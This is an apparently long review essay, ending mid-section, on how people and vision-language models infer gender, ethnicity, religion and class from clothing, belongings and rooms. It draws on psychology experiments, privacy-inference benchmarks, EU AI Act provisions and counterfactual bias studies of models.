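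Richer students may have both lighter skin and more expensive clothes, so clothing could have skewed the results. To control for this, the researchers hid the faces and hair in copies of the photographs and asked a separate group of 32 students to rate the status of the clothes alone. They also controlled for attractiveness, perceived competence and other impressions. With all of these held constant, those who rated the original photographs gave lower status to people with darker skin.

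Skin colour clearly affected the judgements of students of middle and especially high status, but not those of low-status students. Torres and colleagues suggest this may reflect whom each group knows. Wealthy Chileans are mostly light-skinned, so wealthy students may associate light skin with people like themselves, whereas poorer Chileans vary more in skin colour. Unlike Freeman's team, the researchers did not alter anyone's appearance, so another feature that varies with skin colour could explain part of the effect.

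### Why psychologists left dress out

Most research on first impressions has used faces without bodies or clothes, which gives experimenters more control. Hester and Hehman argue that, as a result, psychology's theories explain little about the role of dress, one of the main things people notice.

They give three reasons for the neglect. The first is that dress is complicated. The same jeans make a different impression depending on the rest of the outfit, the wearer, the place and the decade, whereas biology limits how much faces can vary.

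Standard methods also make dress hard to study. Social psychologists have often used experiments that cross two versions of one feature with two versions of another, which gives four combinations. An experiment on dress can easily need far more. Ten outfits on five people in eight places would make 400, before any variation in the colour, fit and fabric of each garment.

Hester and Hehman's third reason is that the researchers who shaped the field were mostly White men from wealthy backgrounds, who may have found dress easier to overlook. They suggest that dress matters most to people who have few other ways to express themselves or the most to lose from a wrong impression, such as poor people, women, and gay and transgender people. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, and the first two would probably have been enough on their own.

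Hester and Hehman propose a model that builds on the interactive one. A viewer combines a person's face and body, dress and context, and interprets them through a "lens" of the viewer's own knowledge and attitudes. For instance, a safety pin on a jacket may identify the wearer as a punk to one viewer and mean nothing to another. Even an intense dislike of punks would have no effect on the second viewer's impression, because they wouldn't recognise the wearer as one.

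### Four kinds of inference from dress

In this model, people draw four kinds of inference from dress. The first is about the wearer's social categories, such as gender, ethnicity, nationality or religion. The second is about what the wearer is thinking or intends to do, as when a viewer sees someone in a wedding outfit and guesses where they are going. Some Black men in the United States wear suits partly to influence this second kind of inference, because formal clothes make strangers and police officers less likely to see them as a threat.

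The third kind concerns status, meaning wealth, class and power. In one set of experiments that Hester and Hehman review, people rated the wearers of "richer" clothes as more competent even when they saw the picture for only 129 milliseconds or had been told to ignore the clothes. In a study of university staff, observers used formal dress as a sign of status for men but not for women. They were right in both cases, because formal dress was related to status only among the men.

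The last kind is aesthetic. A viewer may simply like or dislike an outfit, whatever it suggests about the wearer.

Hester and Hehman chose these four kinds to organise existing research and did not derive them from data, so the boundaries between them are partly a matter of convenience. The clothing experiments show how two of the kinds can combine. The students had to name a social category, race, and the clothes seem to have influenced their answers by suggesting status.

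According to Hester and Hehman, people judge age, gender and race accurately from faces alone, but do only slightly better than chance for religion, politics and sexual orientation. Dress can therefore add more to guesses about these last three. People also choose what they wear, sometimes to tell others who they are, so dress may be a more reliable guide than the shape of a face.

The little research on dress and social categories has mostly concerned sexual orientation. A ring of keys on the belt, for example, has been a recognised sign of lesbian identity in North America for decades. In surveys, lesbians and gay men readily named clothing style, fit and jewellery as useful cues. Heterosexual students knew the same cues but called them stereotypes and were reluctant to rely on them. People may be unwilling to admit using a cue they know, so a survey can miss cue use that an experiment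 would detect.

Some lesbians and gay men also report pressure to dress in a recognisable way. This pressure makes dress a more accurate cue, because more of them follow the convention. Hester and Hehman cite evidence that the pressure is weakening among younger people. If so, the same clothes would gradually become a less accurate cue.

### Religious dress and colour

Hester and Hehman describe a cross or a rosary as an "identity claim". People who see one infer that its owner is Christian and then apply any stereotypes they hold about Christians. But how much the object reveals about its owner depends on why they have it.

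Their example is the headscarf in Iran, which became compulsory for women after the revolution of 1979. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the women in a city are devout, and that 80% of the devout women and 10% of the others wear a headscarf by choice. A woman in a headscarf is then devout with a probability of

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 92\%.$$

If the law then requires every woman to wear a headscarf, the probability that a woman wearing one is devout falls to 60%, the same as for any woman in the city. An observer can no longer use the headscarf to judge an individual's devotion, although it may still help them guess which country a photograph comes from.

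Observers who know that the law requires women to wear headscarves can allow for this, but those who have only seen headscarves where women choose them may still infer that a wearer is devout. An experiment to test whether people make this correction would need to show them the same woman with and without a headscarf and vary what they know about the place.

The meaning of a colour depends even more on convention. Hester and Hehman report that the Western association between pink and women arose only in the 1940s. Black became common in South Korean women's clothing only in the 1980s. A pink shirt in a Western photograph from 1920 therefore does not indicate the wearer's gender as it would in one from 1960.

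Most experiments on the colour of clothes test whether red makes the wearer look more attractive or dominant, not how much colour changes a viewer's guess about gender. The historical evidence shows that people can learn to associate a colour with women within a few decades, but it doesn't show how much weight they give that colour when they can also see the face and body.

How people apply racial and ethnic categories also varies by country. In *What is socially constructed about race?*, Osanami Törngren, Nyström and Moriuchi (2026) asked 88 students in Japan, Sweden and the United States to classify 24 photographs of faces as Asian, Black, Latinx, Middle Eastern, Mixed or White. Students in the three countries classified the same faces differently, even though eye-tracking found no difference in which facial features they looked at.

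The researchers did not vary dress or setting, so these differences came from the observers. The results of the clothing experiments may therefore not hold elsewhere. Students who had to choose between "White" and "Black" might have called the midpoint face "Mixed" if they could, and a janitor's uniform can make people more likely to choose "Black" only where they associate the uniform with Black people. Hester and Hehman make a similar point about their own review, in which most studies showed White Americans to White American viewers.

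### Rooms without their occupants

People also form impressions of someone they cannot see. In *A room with a cue*, the study of offices and bedrooms, different observers formed similar impressions of the same occupant, and these impressions were somewhat accurate.

Some cues in a room are traces of what the occupant does. A snowboard in the corner suggests that the occupant snowboards and perhaps enjoys risk, and a very tidy desk suggests that they are organised. Other cues are identity claims, such as a cross on the wall.

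Stereotypes about sex and race were partly responsible for both the observers' agreement and their accuracy. The observers seem to have inferred the occupant's sex or race from the room, then used stereotypes about that group to judge the occupant's personality. For example, two people who see flowered bedding may both assume that the occupant is a woman and therefore rate the occupant as warm.

Their agreement would then show that they share a stereotype, and they would agree just as strongly if the bedroom belonged to a man. The COCO captions in which the person in bed is described as female may reflect the same kind of agreement.

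The stereotypes also made judgements more accurate on average, so the observers' guesses about sex or race, and the beliefs they attached to them, must have been right often enough to help.

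## How models infer identity from dress, belongings and rooms

Computer systems also infer a person's gender from the surroundings, which researchers first studied in image captioning. Around 2018, captioning systems trained on the COCO dataset tended to write "man" when a picture contained a snowboard. *Women also Snowboard* (2018), by Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues, made the problem well known. In one of its examples, a standard system described a woman at a desk as a man, relying most on the computer in front of her. Such systems also exaggerated patterns in their training data, so a word in 60% of the training captions might appear in 70% of the captions they wrote.

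Hendricks and colleagues trained their system to favour neither gender word when the person was hidden and to choose confidently when the person was visible. They then measured how often captions used the wrong gender word, whether the ratio of women to men matched the labels, and whether the evidence for the word lay on the person. The new training improved all three. But the gender labels came from COCO's captions, whose writers sometimes guessed from the scene too.

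### What newer models do when the face is hidden

Newer models mostly avoid wrong gender words by leaving gender out. Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested four models on 60 pictures of faceless workers for each of 15 occupations, and three of the models described nearly all the workers in gender-neutral terms. The fourth, LLaVA, called 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners male. Counting wrong gender words in captions would therefore show almost no errors in the other three models.

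The table gives the percentage of pictures for which each model answered "male" when the researchers told it to guess.

| Occupation | Women among US workers | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Librarian | 85% | 63% | 52% | 78% | 77% |
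| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |

No picture shows a face, so the differences between occupations must come from other cues. Qwen2-VL labeled 67% of the nurses and none of the firefighters female. But those pictures differ in clothes, tools and setting, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

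The answers don't simply follow stereotypes about jobs either. Qwen2-VL answered "female" for 37% of the pilots and only 15% of the florists, although women are far more common among florists. The image generator may have given some figures a slightly more masculine build. A human annotator discarded pictures with visible gender markers, but could easily have missed a small difference in shoulder width.

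When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL to list visual cues before guessing gender, it described one florist's green shirt, beige apron and crate of flowers. It wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women but that the job is not specific to one gender, and then answered "male".

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also looked for gender associations inside the networks. For each patch of a picture, they took the model's internal vector and found the 20 closest words in a balanced list of male and female terms. They counted each male word as −1 and each female word as +1, averaged them, and used the patches with the strongest associations to score the picture. For babysitters, the score leaned female even though the models usually answered "male". Male associations kept growing towards the output, while female ones peaked in the middle to late layers and then weakened.

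A model that labels a babysitter male may therefore still have detected the toys and the nursery. It is less clear how much weight the internal score deserves, because the score correlated only moderately (0.52) with a classifier that the researchers trained separately to predict gender from the same vectors.

Models most likely use dress and build when these are clear and lean towards "male" when they are not. That would explain both these results and GPT-4o's high accuracy on photographs of real people with the face removed, which were fairly clear cases, with hair, bodies and clothes visible.

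Models can also overestimate how often a picture reveals gender. Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*, asked three small open models whether various private attributes, including gender, were present in 8,000 photographs. All three models marked gender as present in 382 photographs where the human annotator had marked it absent.

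The researchers checked 50 of these pictures, and the models were right in only 18%. The most common mistakes involved statues, drawings and dolls, partly because the researchers counted only living people. But the mistakes also included people whose gender nobody could make out, for example because they wore a helmet.

### Ethnicity, nationality and religion

Direct tests are much scarcer for ethnicity, nationality and religion. A good test would show a model the same person with and without a turban, or with the face hidden, and ask for the person's religion. Few or no such experiments on current models seem to have been published, and the closest substitutes have serious weaknesses.

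Raj, Wei and colleagues (2026) cover the most groups in *VIGNETTE*. They used an image generator to make pictures of people with 167 identities, such as "Sikh", "Greek" or "wealthy", doing 75 activities, and joined the pictures in pairs. In the recognition part of the test, a model might receive a picture of a Sikh man cooking beside a Christian man painting. It must choose whether the Sikh, the Christian, both or neither is cooking, which requires working out which man is which.

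Three open models scored low on Sikh figures, even though the figures wore turbans. They did well with Russian and French figures and badly with German and Greek ones. Raj and colleagues conclude that models recognise dominant groups but fail with marginalised ones, even when the visual markers are explicit. The nationality results don't fit this conclusion well, because Germans are not a marginalised group.

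The low scores may have other causes. A model that can't tell whether a man is praying or reading will get the question wrong even if it recognises him as a Sikh, and the models were consistently poor at recognising praying, painting and farming.

Nobody in a synthetic picture is actually Greek, so the right answer is just the word that the researchers typed into the image generator. The models had to match that generator's typical picture of a Greek person, which may look quite different from real Greeks. Faces were visible throughout, so the low score for Sikhs can't show how much the models rely on turbans. It does suggest that even a strong religious cue doesn't guarantee the right label, at least in these fairly small models.

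A person's apparent ethnicity can also change how a model recognises the clothes or food in the same picture. Kim, Thu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tom Eats Kimchi*, collected pictures of food, festivals and clothing from Azerbaijan, Myanmar, South Korea, the UK and the US, each with at least one person in it. They masked the person's facial features and asked an image generator to fill them in as African, Caucasian, East Asian and South Asian, making four new versions. The full set has about 2,500 images. They then asked three models to name the country or culture that the food, festival or clothing came from.

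In one example, a model recognised a Cornish pasty when a white boy was holding it, but called it a large dumpling from China when an East Asian girl was holding it.

On average, accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on the altered pictures, but only 2.0 points lower when the new face resembled the country's main population. Almost all the drops for British and American items were under 15 points, but those for Azerbaijan and Myanmar were often much larger. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three models, lost up to 58 points on items from these less familiar cultures. The models also had trouble naming some dishes. Two of the models lost up to 24 points on Korean and Azerbaijani food when the picture included a South Asian face.

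Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the image generator may have slightly distorted the objects. The small drop for matching faces is only weak evidence against this explanation, because replacing a Korean face with another East Asian one also changes the picture less. The models may also have met some of the original photographs in training, which would make every altered copy look harder.

If the effect is real, models don't treat the face and the dress as separate clues. Such a model would give a traditional Azerbaijani costume less weight as evidence of Azerbaijan when the wearer looks East Asian. Swapping clothes to measure their influence may therefore give different results with different faces.

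People often disagree about whether a picture reveals someone's ethnicity. In *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026), Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues asked 17 volunteers to judge which of 22 private attributes could be inferred from 65 photographs. The volunteers agreed more than 90% of the time on objective attributes such as nudity or financial data, but only 55% to 68% of the time on more subjective ones, including race or ethnicity.

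Models reported most private attributes more often than people did. Race or ethnicity was the only one they consistently reported less often, by about 25%. This gap may reflect training that discourages models from discussing race, so it is weak evidence about what they could infer.

### Photographs with nobody in them

*Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) tested what models can infer about someone from a picture of their surroundings, such as a kitchen or a student's room. In its opening example, a model recognises the logo of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, on a dormitory wall and infers that the occupant is probably from Wisconsin.

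The researchers took pictures from Reddit, where people post under pseudonyms, and chose forums likely to contain suitable ones. They labelled the pictures themselves instead of hiring annotators, to protect the people who had posted them. For each picture, they recorded whatever they could reliably infer about eight attributes: sex, age, income, education, occupation, marital status, home location and the place where the picture was taken. They could search the web but not look at anything else the person had posted.

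In the last step, the researchers read each person's latest 100 comments and dropped any label that the comments contradicted, which left 554 labels. They deliberately left out race, and religion was not among the eight attributes, so the study has no evidence on either.

Seven models then had to infer each labelled attribute. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4V, was right for 77.6% of the labels. The table compares it with Google's Gemini-Pro and the best open model, CogAgent-VQA, on the attributes closest to identity and class.

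| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4V | CogAgent-VQA | Gemini-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 128 | 94.5% | 80.5% | 52.3% |
| Age | 82 | 74.4% | 67.1% | 56.1% |
| Income | 82 | 46.3% | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Home location | 77 | 87.0% | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Place of the picture | 92 | 79.3% | 63.0% | 87.0% |

The scoring was lenient for some attributes. An age range counted as correct if it overlapped the labelled range by more than half. A location counted as correct if the model named the right country, even if the label gave a city. GPT-4V matched the full detail of home location labels only 58% of the time, or 65% when it could zoom in on parts of the picture.

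Gemini-Pro's low score for sex is also partly due to how the researchers scored its answers. It often replied that nobody could infer a person's sex from a picture without a person in it. The researchers counted this as wrong, although it would be a sensible answer for most pictures of rooms.

Income was the hardest attribute for GPT-4V to infer. Song's network was much better at inferring household consumption, probably because the homes in its data came from dozens of countries, whereas Reddit users are likely to be more alike.

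Only 9.7% of the labels came from pictures that showed any part of a person, such as a hand or a reflection. GPT-4V got 88.9% of these labels right and 76.4% of the rest, so it didn't need to see the person. The gap may be partly due to the questions, since more than half of the labels from pictures showing part of a person concerned sex or age.

Tömekçe and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 74.1% to 81.1% for the overall figure. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because many pictures had more than one label, and labels from the same picture are not independent.

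### Why 77.6% doesn't apply to any photograph

The researchers kept a label only if a person could infer the attribute from the picture, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy on arbitrary photographs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful labeller can infer the occupant's sex in 200 of 1,000 pictures of rooms. If a model is right for 94.5% of those 200 and for half of the other 800, it is right for 189 plus about 400 pictures, or about 59% of the total.

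Checking the labels against comments removes more hard cases. Suppose a man has a flowered duvet and a dressing table full of make-up. A labeller might record the occupant as a woman, and a model would probably guess the same. If his comments showed that he was a man, the researchers would drop the label, and the test would lose a case that the model would probably get wrong. The check makes the labels more accurate, but it also favours rooms whose occupants fit the usual associations.

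The remaining labels mix perceived and self-reported identity. The researchers assigned labels based on their own perception and used people's comments only to rule labels out. If someone had never mentioned their sex in the comments, the researchers kept the labeller's guess.

The study therefore measures how often a model reaches the same conclusion as a careful person with enough information. That ability is still worrying because stalkers or data brokers could use it. The researchers spent about 40 hours labelling the pictures, while GPT-4V processed them in five minutes for $12.

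### Newer models and people's own labels

Later studies checked models' inferences against people's own descriptions of themselves. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recruited 251 volunteers from 31 occupations, who each chose ten photographs and described themselves on 12 attributes, including sex, age, region and income. Given all ten photographs and a carefully written prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.7 out of 100 for sex, 85.6 for age, 86.3 for region and 79.1 for income. In a system that first extracted details from the pictures and then combined them, the same model scored 91.4 for sex, 96.1 for age, 96.3 for region and 93.6 for income.

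Only the score for sex is a simple percentage of right answers. For income, an answer close to the truth earned partial credit. For age and region, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models being tested, scored each answer by its similarity to the truth.

These volunteers had also chosen photographs that "subtly rather than explicitly" reflected their attributes, and the research team checked that the pictures and attributes were consistent. This selection, too, favors photographs that reveal personal attributes. Fifty human participants also did well on them, scoring 86.3 on average for age, sex and region together, against 94.6 for the more elaborate system. Some of the pictures also show people, so the results don't isolate the effect of belongings and rooms.

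Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average over all 12 attributes rose from 62.2 with five photographs to 79.7 with ten. This is consistent with the conclusion of *MultiPriv*, a 2025 comparison of more than 50 models, that the main privacy risk comes from reasoning, such as linking details across several images, and not from perception alone. Liu and colleagues found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o misjudged class, they tended to place people in too high a socioeconomic group.

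Results were less impressive for videos that people had posted online. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 508 everyday videos from 58 people in China and asked models to infer facts about the person who made each one, allowing "unknown" as an answer. Sixty people tried to infer the same facts from a sample of the videos.

The researchers describe the models as superhuman, but the reported accuracy figures exclude "unknown" answers. The last column of the table includes them by multiplying the accuracy for gender by the share of cases in which the model gave an answer.

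| Who guessed the gender | Right when answering | "Unknown" | Right out of all cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-VL-Max, whole video | 79.0% | 25.5% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole video | 63.0% | 20.1% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, whole video | 88.3% | 56.5% | 38.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, single frames | 87.9% | 86.1% | 12.3% |
| People | 67.1% | 0% | 67.1% |

A model that answers only when it has good evidence should be right more often than people who always answer. If Qwen-VL-Max had tossed a coin instead of answering "unknown", it would have been right in about 72% of cases, only slightly more often than the people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's caution suggests that most single frames reveal little about who made the video.

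Income was even harder to infer. When Qwen-VL-Max gave an answer, it chose the correct income band from six options 18.4% of the time. People were correct 22.8% of the time, and random guessing would be correct 16.7% of the time.

People appear in about 80% of these videos, although the person on screen may not have made the video. To find out which cues the models used, Zhang and colleagues asked them to name the objects that had influenced each answer, then hid every object of that type and asked again. People in the picture mattered most for physical and professional attributes, and surrounding objects mattered more for income. The models' explanations matched the measured effects well for gender but poorly for some other attributes. They often cited mobile phones, for example, which made their answers less accurate.

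In one case, a model inferred from slow, low-angle shots of stone railings and reflections in water that a video's maker was a woman, because it associated that style with female creators. It also inferred that she was single because no companion or relative appeared. The absence of a partner from one short video is very weak evidence of marital status.

The highest scores come from synthetic data. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested how well models infer attributes from invented social media posts. Google's Gemini gave the intended sex for 99.8% of the posts when it received both text and images. As with the synthetic pictures of Greeks, the score measures agreement with what the test's makers intended, and real people don't always post things that are typical of their sex.

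### What hiding a face protects

Blurring a face makes a person harder to recognise, which is often the main aim, but it does much less to hide traits such as gender or class, because the body, clothes and room still give clues.

The two risks also differ in severity. Tsaprazlis and colleagues sort private attributes into four levels. A recognisable face is in the highest level because it can identify someone without any other information. Religious beliefs and ethnic origin are in the second. Gender, age and occupation are in the third because they identify a person only in combination with other facts. Home interiors and belongings are in the lowest level, which counts as benign. Hiding the face in a photograph taken at home therefore removes the most serious attribute, but a living room that reveals its owner's religion still exposes a second-level one.

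Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Through Their Eyes*, interviewed 17 people in China about what models could infer from their videos. Several blurred parts of what they posted but often doubted that this would protect them against advanced AI. One expected that a model might conclude that a video with a cat in it was made by a young woman.

### The EU's ban on biometric categorisation

European law treats inferences from a person's face differently from inferences from their living room. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that categorise individual people "based on their biometric data" to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural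 characteristics, and gives facial images as an example.

Clothes and furniture are not characteristics of the body. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 likewise exclude categorisation by clothes or accessories, such as scarves or crosses, from biometric categorisation. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. But on this reading, the EU's AI Act bans a system that infers that a woman is Muslim from the shape of her face and allows one that infers it from her headscarf. Inferences from an empty living room fall outside the ban even more clearly.

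Models also infer gender, nationality and class, which aren't on the list of forbidden conclusions. The ban wouldn't stop a system from doing so, even from a face.

The distinction is hard to apply to a vision-language model that processes the whole photograph. If the model answers "Muslim" for a woman in a headscarf, the answer may depend on the scarf, her skin colour, her features or all three. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that models can combine such cues, and a model's explanation may not show which ones it used. To show that a system relies only on clothing, its maker would have to vary the face and the headscarf separately, but such experiments are missing for religion.

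The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, can still apply to inferences from a headscarf or a room. It covers any information about an identifiable person and gives extra protection to data on religious beliefs and ethnic origin, whether or not the data come from a face. A company that guesses its named customers' religion from pictures of their homes would have to comply with it.

### A technical defence

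Some researchers have tried to protect the whole picture instead of just the face. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can See Through You?*, make changes to a photograph that are meant to be hard for people to notice but that lead a model to refuse private questions. Their method looks for an altered image $I'$, close to the original $I$, that solves

$$\min_{I'}\; 0.6\,L_{\text{private}}(I') + 0.4\,L_{\text{ordinary}}(I') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert I'-I\rVert_\infty \le \tfrac{6}{255}.$$

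The first term is small when the model is likely to reply "unknown" or "don't know" to questions about, say, the owner's income. The second is small when the model is unlikely to reply that way to ordinary questions, such as what is on the table. The condition on the right limits the change in each colour value to 6 on the 0 to 255 scale. A program starts with the original photograph and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to lower the total.

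Fan and colleagues tested this on 522 COCO photographs, more than half of them without people. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered.

| Model | Private questions, original | Private questions, protected | Ordinary questions, original | Ordinary questions, protected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLIP2 | 77.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 93.6% | 13.6% | 97.0% | 94.7% |
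| Otter | 93.1% | 24.8% | 93.4% | 88.6% |

Masking or replacing the sensitive regions of a picture worked much less well, and the models still answered between 61% and 70% of the private questions. For photographs without people, the new method reduced one model's answer rate on income questions from 99% to 14%.

The test counts all answers, whether or not they are correct, because nobody knows the private details of the people behind the COCO photographs. Some of the answers the method suppressed may have been worthless guesses. The protection was also weaker for questions that the program had not used when altering the picture. InstructBLIP still answered 32% of these, and Otter 36%.

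More seriously, the changes mostly failed when the researchers gave the protected pictures to a different model. Someone who posts a photograph can't choose which model a stranger will use on it, so a defence that works against only one model offers little protection. All three models are also old and much weaker than current ones.

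## How models judge the same person in different clothes or places

Researchers can test whether clothes or setting affect a model's judgement by changing them, keeping the person the same, and comparing the answers. A different answer shows that the model used the changed cue, but not that it first assigned the person an identity. A model that suggests a lower salary for a man when he is pictured in a mosque may have inferred that he is Muslim, or that the picture was taken in a country where wages are lower.

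Four studies from 2025 and 2026 test how models judge the same person in different clothes or places. All the people are computer-generated, so there are no facts about them to check the judgements against.

### Fifty versions of a face

In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) started with 500 generated faces that varied in age, gender, ethnicity and body type. Each person looked straight at the camera with a neutral expression, against a white background and without make-up, jewellery, glasses or a hat. An image editor then produced about 50 versions of each face, each with one change, such as a beard, red lipstick or sportswear. The researchers checked 90% of the roughly 25,000 pictures by eye and replaced the faulty ones.

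Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters judged 15,726 of these pictures, which covered 34 kinds of change. The researchers generated pictures with headscarves but left them out of the judging, so the study provides no evidence about religious dress.

For each picture, the models answered 25 questions with two options, such as "wealthy" or "poor", "competent" or "incompetent", and "honest" or "fraudulent". The researchers told the models to pick one based only on visible appearance. Because the order of the options can affect a model's answer, they asked each question 12 times, using four arrangements of the options with three random seeds each.

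If $\phi$ is the share of the valid answers that choose the more favourable option, the signed shift for one question is

$$\Delta = \phi(\text{changed picture}) - \phi(\text{original picture}).$$

If a model calls a woman wealthy in 5 of 12 answers about the original picture and in 9 of 12 when she wears business clothes, the shift is 9/12 − 5/12, or about +0.33. If the same clothes reduce "friendly" from 8 answers to 7, the shift for that question is about −0.08, and the average over the two questions is +0.125. The published figures average over all 25 questions, so shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out.

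The table gives the average shift across the six models for some of the changes.

| Change to the original picture | Young | Middle-aged | Elderly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business clothes | +0.085 | +0.127 | +0.162 |
| Smart casual clothes | +0.081 | +0.126 | +0.172 |
| Casual clothes | +0.021 | +0.054 | +0.097 |
| Streetwear | −0.067 | −0.022 | +0.017 |
| Worn or distressed clothes | −0.174 | −0.173 | −0.148 |
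| Full beard (men only) | +0.069 | +0.073 | +0.092 |
| Red lipstick (women only) | +0.071 | +0.070 | +0.059 |
| Thick-rimmed glasses | +0.033 | +0.054 | +0.065 |
| Messy hair | −0.055 | −0.065 | −0.066 |
| Acne | −0.065 | −0.054 | −0.038 |
| Cap | −0.010 | +0.002 | −0.011 |

Clothing style moved the answers most. Nine of the 34 changes were clothing styles, and they made up about three-fifths of the total when the average shifts are added up regardless of direction. Kolli and colleagues also found that about 15 of the 34 changes made up nearly 80% of the total shift, ignoring its direction. If every change had mattered equally, 15 would have made up 44%, so the effects are concentrated, though less than the paper's reference to "a few" visual cues suggests.

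The size of the shift also depended on the question. Averaged over all the changes, the share of "stylish" answers rose by 0.244 and the share of "wealthy" answers by 0.114, while answers about honesty and loyalty barely changed. Kolli and colleagues call this pattern a bias towards judgements that people associate with appearance. "Bias" seems harsh for some questions, since a model that calls torn clothes unstylish has answered the question it was given. Clothes are also some evidence of wealth. They are much weaker evidence of competence, but a model that must choose between "competent" and "incompetent" from a picture has little other evidence.

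### Full-length pictures

Kolli and colleagues point out a flaw in their clothing results. The original pictures show only the head and shoulders, while those that vary the clothes show the whole body, which makes the face smaller and reveals the person's build. The shift in judgments from the original picture therefore combines the effects of clothing, framing, face size and visible build.

Every clothing picture is full-length, so framing alone can't easily explain differences between outfits. When the three age groups are weighted by size, business clothes raised the share of favourable answers by about 0.11 and worn clothes lowered it by about 0.17. The difference of 0.28 between the two outfits is the largest in the study.

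The flaw matters more for some of the study's other claims, such as the claim that age amplifies the effect of clothes. When business clothes are compared with casual ones, the gain hardly depends on age, at 0.064 for young people, 0.073 for middle-aged people and 0.065 for elderly people. Kolli and colleagues base their claim on the shift for smart casual clothes, which doubles between young and elderly people, but the shift rises by a similar amount, between 0.065 and 0.091, for eight of the nine styles, including streetwear and sportswear.

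Much of the rise may therefore come from something that all the full-length pictures share. For instance, faces are small in these pictures, which makes wrinkles harder to see, so an elderly person may look younger. The prompt for the clothing pictures specified the person's gender but not their age or build, so the image editor had to infer these from the original face.

The results for body type are more reliable. The gain from business clothes over casual ones was 0.053 for thin people and 0.104 for people generated as obese. Kolli and colleagues suggest that smart clothes may partly offset the models' less favourable judgements of heavier people. Alternatively, the image editor may have made heavier people slimmer when it put them in suits.

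Kolli and colleagues also report that worn clothes lower judgements more than formal clothes raise them, and they compare this with the greater weight people give to negative information. The difference between the two effects depends on the baseline. If full-length framing alone lowered the share of favourable answers by 0.03, the effects would be about equal. A full-length picture of each person in plain clothes would have provided a proper baseline.

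The pictures with beards, lipstick or glasses don't have this problem because they keep the original framing. These features shifted answers by about 0.05 to 0.08 on average, so even small items of dress near the face can affect a model's judgement.

A few cues had opposite effects on men and women. Long hair lowered the share of favourable answers by 0.021 for men and raised it by 0.006 for women, and multiple piercings showed a similar pattern. These effects are small, but they are the closest the study comes to evidence that perceived gender affects how a model interprets dress. The hair result has another possible explanation, since many of the women may already have had fairly long hair, so the change would have made less difference to them.

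### Comparing clothes with age, body type, ethnicity and gender

For demographic features, Kolli and colleagues used a different measure, the spread between groups. For each question, they calculated each group's average share of favourable answers, using only the original pictures, and took the standard deviation of those averages. The mean spread over the 25 questions was 0.075 for age, 0.069 for body type, 0.038 for ethnicity and 0.030 for gender.

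The 0.030 for gender and the shift of 0.11 for business clothes are on different scales, so they don't show that clothes matter almost four times as much as gender. The gender figure is a standard deviation, which for two groups is half the gap between them. If a model chooses the favourable option for 53% of men and 47% of women, the gap is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.03.

The last column below shows the gap between the highest and lowest groups, calculated from each spread. Except for gender, these gaps are rough estimates that assume the groups are evenly spaced.

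| Feature | Groups | Reported spread | Approximate gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 3 | 0.075 | 0.18 |
| Body type | 3 | 0.069 | 0.17 |
| Ethnicity | 5 | 0.038 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 2 | 0.030 | 0.06 |

The answer depends on which outfits are compared. The difference between worn and business clothes is 0.28, larger than any of these gaps. The difference between casual and business clothes is about 0.07, close to the gap for gender and well below the one for age. If anything, these figures understate the effect of clothes, because shifts in opposite directions on different questions cancel out, while the spread counts every gap in full.

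The spread also varied by model and by attribute. For gender, it ranged from 0.015 in Qwen3-VL to 0.043 in Gemma 3. LLaVA had a spread of 0.119 for body type but only 0.034 for ethnicity.

The original pictures also limit the comparison because they leave out make-up and jewellery, and the prompt asked for hair tucked behind the ears. The spread for gender therefore mostly reflects the face and neck, whereas ordinary photographs of men and women also differ in dress. Each group also contains different faces, so its average partly depends on which faces the generator produced. Editing only the faces in real photographs would come closer to changing gender or ethnicity without changing the clothes.

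### The same person in a church, a mosque or a poorer home

Kolli's team left the background white. Thoughtworks' *Cultural counterfactuals* instead keeps each person's appearance the same and changes the place. It uses an image editor to insert generated pictures of people, who vary in race, age and gender, into real photographs of places. The paper's 59,827 images form 10,331 sets, each showing one person in several settings.

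| What the setting varies | Settings for each person | Images | Sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religion | 6 (Christian, Muslim, Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and Shinto places of worship) | 30,978 | 5,163 |
| Country | 8 (Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Morocco, South Africa and the US) | 21,352 | 2,669 |
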